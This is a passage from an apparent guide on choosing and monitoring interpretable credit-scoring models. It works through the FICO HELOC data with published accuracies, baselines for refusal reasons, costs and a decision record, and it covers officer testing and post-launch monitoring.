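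If each officer judges 12 wrong outputs in each condition, and the benefit varies between officers with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 officers are just enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65% with 80% power. If a quarter of the applications have wrong outputs, each officer reviews 96 applications in total, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. If only a tenth have wrong outputs, each officer reviews 240, which takes eight hours.

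Including extra errors saves time but may make officers more suspicious than they would be at work. Seeing the model's score made the fraud analysts less accurate in the first study, where half of the purchases were fraudulent, but more accurate in the second, which used the real fraud rate. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts' expectations about fraud may have contributed to the difference. A bank that can spread the sessions over several weeks should keep the share of errors close to the real one.

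Because officers review the same applications, the bank can also check how often they agree. A lender should care if an applicant's result depends on which officer reviews the application. In the first fraud study, analysts agreed on 77% of shared purchases with the data alone, 63% with the score, and 85% with the score and LIME. These figures are rough because the shared sets were small.

If there are too few officers for a clear result, the bank should report the range of effects that fits the data. Before the test, it can use simulated users or lay people to narrow down the designs, but they should not replace the officers.

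Testing whether people can simulate a model requires no comparison group. The ward in the earlier example wanted nurses to get the correct total in at least 19 cases out of 20. If the true rate were only 95%, 59 correct totals in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Twenty nurses could therefore provide reasonable evidence by scoring three charts each, if they made no mistakes. With one mistake, the ward would need about 93 totals. Both numbers assume that mistakes are independent, so if one nurse makes several, the ward should find out why before it tests more charts.

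### Monitoring after launch

Neither fraud study observed the analysts in live use, but the studies' measures are a starting point for monitoring. For each case, the system should log the inputs, the model version, the output, the explanation exactly as the user saw it, the user's decision, the time taken and any referral to a senior colleague. It should add the real outcome if it becomes known. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it also needs a second officer to review a random sample of refusals.

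People's behavior is better evidence than their self-reports. The fraud analysts felt more confident in their decisions with LIME, but they did not refer significantly fewer purchases to a senior colleague. A fall in referrals is not bad in itself, since showing the score cut them from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases without a significant change in lost revenue.

Three signs suggest that the original choice no longer holds. The thresholds are illustrative, and each team should set its own before launch.

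| Sign | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model has outgrown the tested size | At each retraining, count the items, terms or longest path, and look for new inputs that combine several facts | Block the release until users have passed a test at the new size |
| The reasons shift at retraining | Run 500 past applications through the old and new versions, and compare decisions and main reasons | If main reasons change in more than 10% of cases, have an expert review the model and brief the users |
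| Users accept everything | Compare how often they overrule the model with how often it is wrong | Plant cases with known errors and measure how many users catch |

The model's reasons for its decisions can change even when its accuracy and most of the decisions stay the same. Officers who have learned that the model penalises short employment may then keep looking for that pattern after it has gone. The log can also show that explanations hardly vary. In the first fraud study, one input appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, and the researchers suspect that this is why analysts liked LIME least.

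If the model is wrong on 10% of applications and officers overrule it on 0.5%, they catch at most one error in 20. The low rate alone doesn't prove that they have stopped checking, since the model may have improved or its errors may be impossible to spot from the file. The lender can find out by planting cases with known errors, as long as the software stops them before they affect a real applicant. With 100 planted cases a quarter, it can estimate the share of errors officers catch to within about 10 percentage points. If officers caught 65% in the original test and now catch 40%, the lender should change the display or the workload and test again. Until then, it shouldn't count their review as a safeguard.

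## A lending model worked through from requirements to launch

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released data on home-equity loans and challenged researchers to build an explainable model of default. Several teams have published results on these data, so we can use them to follow an imaginary lender's choice from requirements to launch. The lender's thresholds, scores out of ten, costs, default rate and sample applicant are illustrative, but the accuracies and error rates come from published studies.

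### The data and the published results

A home-equity line of credit lets homeowners borrow up to a limit against their share of the home's value. Customers requested credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, according to Hugging Face's *HELOC* page. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, describe 10,459 borrowers who received such a line between March 2000 and March 2002. The model has to predict whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. In the data, 5,459 borrowers did and 5,000 did not.

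The 23 inputs all come from credit reports. They include the average age of the borrower's accounts, the share of accounts never paid late, the share of the credit limit in use and the number of recent credit enquiries. One input, ExternalRiskEstimate, is itself a kind of credit score.

The data have limits that affect the later steps. FICO resampled them, so the 52% default rate doesn't reflect the real rate. They include only approved applicants, so they can't show how refused applicants would have behaved. Some records contain nothing but −9, the code for "no credit record". OpenML, a public dataset repository, removes these records from its version. Davis and colleagues also excluded them, leaving 9,871 records.

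Davis and colleagues compared several models by five-fold cross-validation:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule: refuse if ExternalRiskEstimate is below 72 | 70.71% | 0.706 | 31.13% | 27.57% |
| Shallow optimal tree | 72.28% | 0.742 | 28.25% | 27.21% |
| Two-layer additive model | 74.12% | 0.810 | 30.31% | 21.77% |
| Random forest of 140 trees | 73.77% | 0.798 | 29.71% | 23.01% |
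| Neural network | 74.75% | 0.814 | 28.31% | 22.42% |

A team mostly from Duke University, including Rudin, entered the two-layer additive model in the challenge and described it in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). They divided the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments. Within a group, each input earns points according to the band its value falls in, and a formula converts the group's total into a probability of default. The model then combines the ten probabilities, each with its own weight, into a final risk.

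Davis and colleagues say that the neural network outperforms every other model they tested. The Duke team's later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), concludes that an interpretable model need not lose accuracy. In the Duke team's ten-fold comparison, the additive model was right in 73.8% of cases, XGBoost (a boosted-tree method) in 73.2% and a two-layer neural network in 73.1%. Each team found the model it favoured slightly ahead. In the study by Davis and colleagues, the network's lead of 0.63 points is smaller than the standard error of either model's accuracy (0.98 and 0.88 points), so these data do not establish that one is better.

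Input preparation made more difference. XGBoost was right in only 70.9% of cases when the Duke team gave it the original values instead of bands. A lender that compared a carefully banded additive model with XGBoost on raw inputs would wrongly attribute most of a three-point lead to the additive form.

### Four audiences, four requirements

The lender writes one requirement for each group of people who have to understand something about the model.

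| Audience | Testable requirement (thresholds illustrative) | Property it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Every notice names at most four facts from the applicant's file, and these are the facts that raised the score most against a baseline fixed in advance | Faithful reasons for one decision |
| Loan officer | Officers find at least 70% of the errors planted in refused files, and more than colleagues who see only the score | Decomposability, if the test shows that it helps |
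| Validator | The validator can plot the full effect of every input, and risk never moves the wrong way for an input with an agreed direction | Decomposability |
| Retraining team | Two people who retrain the model separately on the same data get the same points to three decimal places | Algorithmic transparency |

The agreed directions come with the data. For example, a longer credit history must never raise the predicted risk. The Duke team met this condition by forbidding negative points for the relevant bands. Tree ensembles can meet it too, as Kurzelewski and Radzikowski showed in *Heloc credits* by enforcing the same directions in XGBoost. The requirement to plot full effects is harder for an ensemble to meet, because the effect of one input can depend on many others.

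None of the four audiences has to recompute a score, so the lender does not require simulatability. The challenge's organisers tested something close to simulatability. According to the Duke team, judges received partial explanations of four cases and tried to predict the model's outputs, but could not use the entrants' interactive tools or check whether an explanation was faithful to its model. FICO ranked the Duke entry first in its own evaluation but did not tell the team how it judged the entries. A lender that copied the organisers' test would favour explanations that are easy to calculate with, which its audiences do not need.

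### Screening before weighting

Many teams choose between models by scoring each one on several criteria and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose the lender gives accuracy a weight of 0.6, reasons for refusal 0.3 and retraining 0.1. All the scores below are illustrative.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasons | Retraining | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 7.7 |
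| Additive model | 6 | 9 | 8 | 3.6 + 2.7 + 0.8 = 7.1 |

The opaque model wins, even though its score for reasons is below the minimum of 5 that the lender had set. Adding the scores lets high accuracy make up for inadequate reasons, but an applicant who receives the wrong reasons gains nothing from the model's accuracy on other people.

A small change in the weights can also change the result. If the lender moves 0.1 of the weight from accuracy to reasons, the additive model wins by 7.4 to 7.0. The accuracy scores are as arbitrary as the weights. If the scale runs from 0 for the one-rule model's 70.71% to 10 for the neural network's 74.75%, the Duke model's 74.12% scores 8.4 instead of 6. With the original weights, an additive model with that accuracy score would total 8.5 and win easily.

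With screening, the lender first removes every model that misses a minimum, then compares the rest. The opaque model scores 3 for reasons, which is below the minimum, so the lender removes it whatever the weights.

The objection is that minimums are judgements too, and they can produce worse results than weights. A model that scores 10 for accuracy and 4.9 for reasons would fail, while one that scores 6 and 5.0 would pass. If the scores come from a test on 100 cases, the difference of 0.1 may be chance. A lender with many minimums may also find that no model meets them all.

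This is a good reason to set the minimums carefully, but it doesn't justify using the weighted total, which depends on judgements that are harder to see. The lender should set each minimum before it has results, write down where it comes from, and check whether a slightly different one would change the outcome. In the example, the same model is the only one to pass with any minimum above 3 and up to 9. If a promising model narrowly fails, the lender can test it on more cases or try to improve it. If no model passes, the requirements conflict and somebody has to decide openly which one to relax.

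The four requirements rule out three of the published models. The one-rule model fails because its only possible reason is a low credit score, which gives the applicant no specific information. The random forest and the neural network fail the validator's requirement.

The applicant's requirement would also be hard to meet with the neural network. Davis and colleagues explained its outputs with LIME and found that LIME's approximation gave the same classification as the network for 1,935 of 1,973 test cases. For the other 38, the explanation would have supported the opposite decision. Agreement on the 1,935 doesn't prove that the reasons were right. LIME also tested the network on impossible applicants. Of 5,000 variants it generated, 2,257 had more accounts in good standing than accounts in total. A modified version that allowed for correlations between inputs still produced 1,915 such variants.

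The remaining candidates are the shallow tree, the two-layer model and a single-layer version of it, which adds the points for all inputs directly. The tree passes as long as its search finishes and finds a single best tree. The Duke team's basic method trains the two additive models with a series of logistic regressions that penalize large weights, so anyone who uses the same bands should get the same points. The optional last step for the two-layer model, which adjusts both layers together by stochastic gradient descent, would remove that guarantee.

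### An input that should go

The points also show a problem with ExternalRiskEstimate. In the Duke team's published table for this input, an estimate of 64 to 70 adds 1.017 points of risk, while the code for "no credit record" adds 1.094. An applicant with no credit record therefore rates as slightly riskier than one with a fairly poor score. That may reflect a real pattern, but the validator has to decide whether the lender is willing to act on it.

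The external score also tends to outweigh the other inputs. In an XGBoost model by Kurzelewski and Radzikowski, it was about nine times as important as the next input. They removed it because "your external score is low" gives an applicant nothing to act on. They also found that the other inputs could predict it with an average error of 5.5%, so a model without it may perform almost as well. The lender therefore decides to leave it out if this lowers the AUC by no more than 0.01 (illustrative). The published accuracies all come from models that include it, so the lender will have to measure the loss itself.

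### The reasons for one refusal

The Duke team's sample case, "Demo 1", has a predicted default risk of 95.2%. The late-payment group contributes 1.973 to the final score and the group for the age of accounts contributes 1.947. From these two groups, the Duke team list four leading factors:

- a poor payment record in the past 12 months
- 95% or fewer of the accounts never paid late
- an average account age of 48 months or less
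- an average account age of 69 months or less

The last two are bands of the same input, so a notice based on this list should mention only three facts.

The contributions are also measured from zero, as if the applicant were compared with somebody whose late-payment record implied no risk of default. No such person exists, because the formula never produces a risk of exactly zero. The two groups differ by only 0.026, so a comparison with real borrowers could easily reverse their order.

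The single-layer model makes this easy to examine, because each reason is a subtraction:

reason for input *j* = *fⱼ*(applicant) − *fⱼ*(baseline)

where *fⱼ* gives the points for input *j*. The table applies this to an illustrative applicant with a predicted risk of 52%, at a lender that refuses anyone above about 17%. It shows four inputs and assumes that the others are the same for everyone.

| Input | Applicant's points | Minus the best possible points | Minus the average approved applicant's | Minus the points of applicants who barely passed |
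|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts never paid late | 0.9 | 0.9 − (−0.7) = **1.6** | 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1.0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average age of accounts | 0.7 | 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3 | 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7 | 0.7 − (−0.1) = **0.8** |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.8 | 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 | 0.8 − (−0.3) = **1.1** | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 0.3 | 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6 | 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
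| Total gap | | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The top reason depends on the baseline. It is late payments when the applicant is compared with a perfect file, credit use when compared with the average approved applicant, and short credit history when compared with people who barely passed. All three lists are faithful, because the same model produced the points and the reasons add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. An interpretable model therefore removes doubt about whether the reasons are accurate, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

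Lenders with opaque models face the same choice and have more to calculate. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) takes a reference point among accepted applicants and divides the gap in risk between the applicant and that point across the inputs. For an additive score, this gives the same result as subtraction. For a boosted-tree model, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts the inputs into six groups and runs the model on all 64 combinations, taking each group's values from either the applicant or the reference applicant. A group may still be too broad to name in a notice, since a high figure for revolving credit could come from a large balance or a low limit.

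The same paper points out that the Shapley rule does not determine which reference to use, and that recalibrating a model can change who counts as a passing reference. A lender could then send two identical applicants different reasons, one in March and the other in April, even though the points for each input had not changed.

The lender uses applicants who barely passed as the comparison group, because they show where this applicant fell short of approval. It keeps that group fixed until the next review and asks its lawyers to check the method against Regulation B. The notice lists the short credit history, credit use and late payments, in that order. It leaves out the enquiries, which account for only 0.1 of the 1.8 points. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a notice need not explain how a factor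 counted against the applicant.

### What the requirements cost

The lender may lose some accuracy by screening out the neural network. To estimate that loss in dollars, the lender assumes that a missed default costs $10,000 and a wrongly refused loan costs $2,000. Both figures are illustrative, though the Duke team used the same five-to-one ratio when training models on a German credit dataset.

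The answer depends heavily on how many applicants would default. The table compares the additive model with the neural network for 10,000 applicants, using the error rates Davis and colleagues reported.

| Additive model compared with neural network | 10% would default (illustrative) | 52% would default, as in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 6.5 fewer | 34 fewer |
| Good borrowers refused | 180 more | 96 more |
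| Cost | $295,000 more | $146,000 less |

The additive model catches slightly more defaulters but refuses more people who would have repaid. This trade-off saves the lender money in FICO's balanced challenge data, but it costs about $29.50 per application among ordinary applicants, where good borrowers far outnumber defaulters. A lender that compared the models on the challenge data without adjusting for the share of defaulters would wrongly conclude that the additive model saves money.

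At the 10% default rate, the additive model costs about $1.60 less per application than the random forest. The forest would therefore have saved this lender nothing even if it had passed the screening.

These estimates are rough. If the errors in the published rates are independent, the 95% interval for the $29.50 runs from a saving of about $50 to a loss of about $109. A paired test on the lender's own applicants should narrow this interval. The lender had decided in advance to pay up to $150 per application (an illustrative figure) for the four requirements, so it can proceed. If the estimate had been $300, the lender would have had to reconsider whether the validator needs to see every effect.

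The published rates also assume that the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 50% or more in the resampled data. If resampling changed only the proportion of defaulters, a prediction of 50% there corresponds to a risk of about 9% among applicants of whom 10% default. That explains why all the models refuse nearly a third of good borrowers. With the lender's own costs, refusing someone is cheaper only if

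risk × $10,000 > (1 − risk) × $2,000

which means a risk above one in six, or about 17%. The lender should correct the predictions for its real default rate, apply this cut-off to each model and repeat the comparison.

### The decision and its record

Of the remaining models, the shallow tree would cost about $17 more per application than the two-layer model, mainly because it approves more defaulters. The two additive models are almost equally accurate, at 73.8% and 73.6%, with AUCs of 0.806 and 0.805. The Duke team prefer two layers because each group of inputs then has its own risk, which people can inspect. But within a group, the effect of one input on the final score depends on the others, so the lender could no longer work out its reasons by simple subtraction. That matters more to this lender than being able to inspect each group's risk, so it chooses the single-layer model.

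A reviewer who joins the bank in two years should be able to reconstruct the decision from half a page. All amounts and thresholds in this record are illustrative.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Single-layer additive model with 22 inputs for home-equity applications. An officer reviews every refusal. |
| Requirements | Exact reasons for each refusal; officers find 70% of planted errors; every effect can be plotted; retraining is reproducible. Set before any model was fitted. |
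| Rejected | One rule: its only reason is a credit score. Random forest and neural network: no full view of effects. Shallow tree: about $17 more per application than the two-layer additive model. Two-layer model: reasons harder to calculate. |
| Price | About $29.50 per application against the neural network (from −$50 to $109), estimated with the two-layer model's error rates. Limit: $150. |
| Reasons | Applicant's points minus the average for people who barely passed; at most four; comparison group frozen until review. |
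| Weaknesses | Borrowers from 2000 to 2002, all of them approved; resampled default rate; published results include ExternalRiskEstimate. |
| Before launch | Refit on our own applicants. Confirm that dropping ExternalRiskEstimate lowers AUC by no more than 0.01. Test with officers. Legal check of notices. |
| Reopen if | An input or band changes, main reasons change in over 10% of test cases, or officers find fewer than 70% of planted errors. |
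| Owner | Name, date and model version. |

The conditions before launch matter most, because the evidence for the model still comes from other lenders' borrowers. If officers do no better when they see the points than when they see only the score, the lender can still keep the model for the benefit of applicants and validators. But the lender would then need another way to catch errors in the files, such as automatic checks for implausible values.

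### Changing one fact at a time

**No computer at the point of use.** If officers decide at the customer's kitchen table with only a printed credit file, simulatability becomes decisive, because 22 look-ups and a sum are too slow and error-prone. The shallow tree, rejected earlier because of its cost, is now a serious candidate, as is a short scorecard. The Duke team suggest using RiskSLIM to give their own model whole-number points. The lender pays the extra $17 per application for decisions that an officer can make on the spot, so it should keep the tree or scorecard only if officers reach the right result often enough in a timed test. The one-rule model is even easier to use, but its reason for refusal is no more specific than before.

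**Free-text inputs.** Suppose applicants may attach a letter explaining a late payment, and a language model turns the letter into fields for the additive model. The lender's main need is then for decomposable inputs. As with the accountants' letters, each field must record a fact that an officer can check, such as "illness caused the missed payments in March". It should not hold a rating such as "persuasiveness, 1 to 10", which could end up as the main reason in a notice. The FICO data contain no letters, so the lender would have to collect outcomes for each new field before estimating its points. Until then, officers should read the letters themselves and record how they used them.

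**Weekly retraining.** The lender trains a new model every week and has no time for a full review, so algorithmic transparency becomes the deciding criterion. The single-layer model meets it for the points but not for the bands, because the Duke team set the limits of each band with a greedy search. A small change in the data could move a limit from 48 months to 51, and applicants whose accounts average 49 months would then look riskier. The lender should fix the bands, the comparison group and the penalty on large weights, and let only the points change.

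The lender should also ask what weekly retraining would achieve. The outcome takes 24 months to observe, so the newest borrowers with complete records opened their accounts two years ago. Retraining on their records can't capture how last month's layoffs have changed what a late payment means. The Duke team argue that after an economic shock lenders have to adjust their models themselves, which is hard to do without knowing what each input contributes. For such adjustments, the ability to edit one set of points is more useful than a guarantee about the training procedure.
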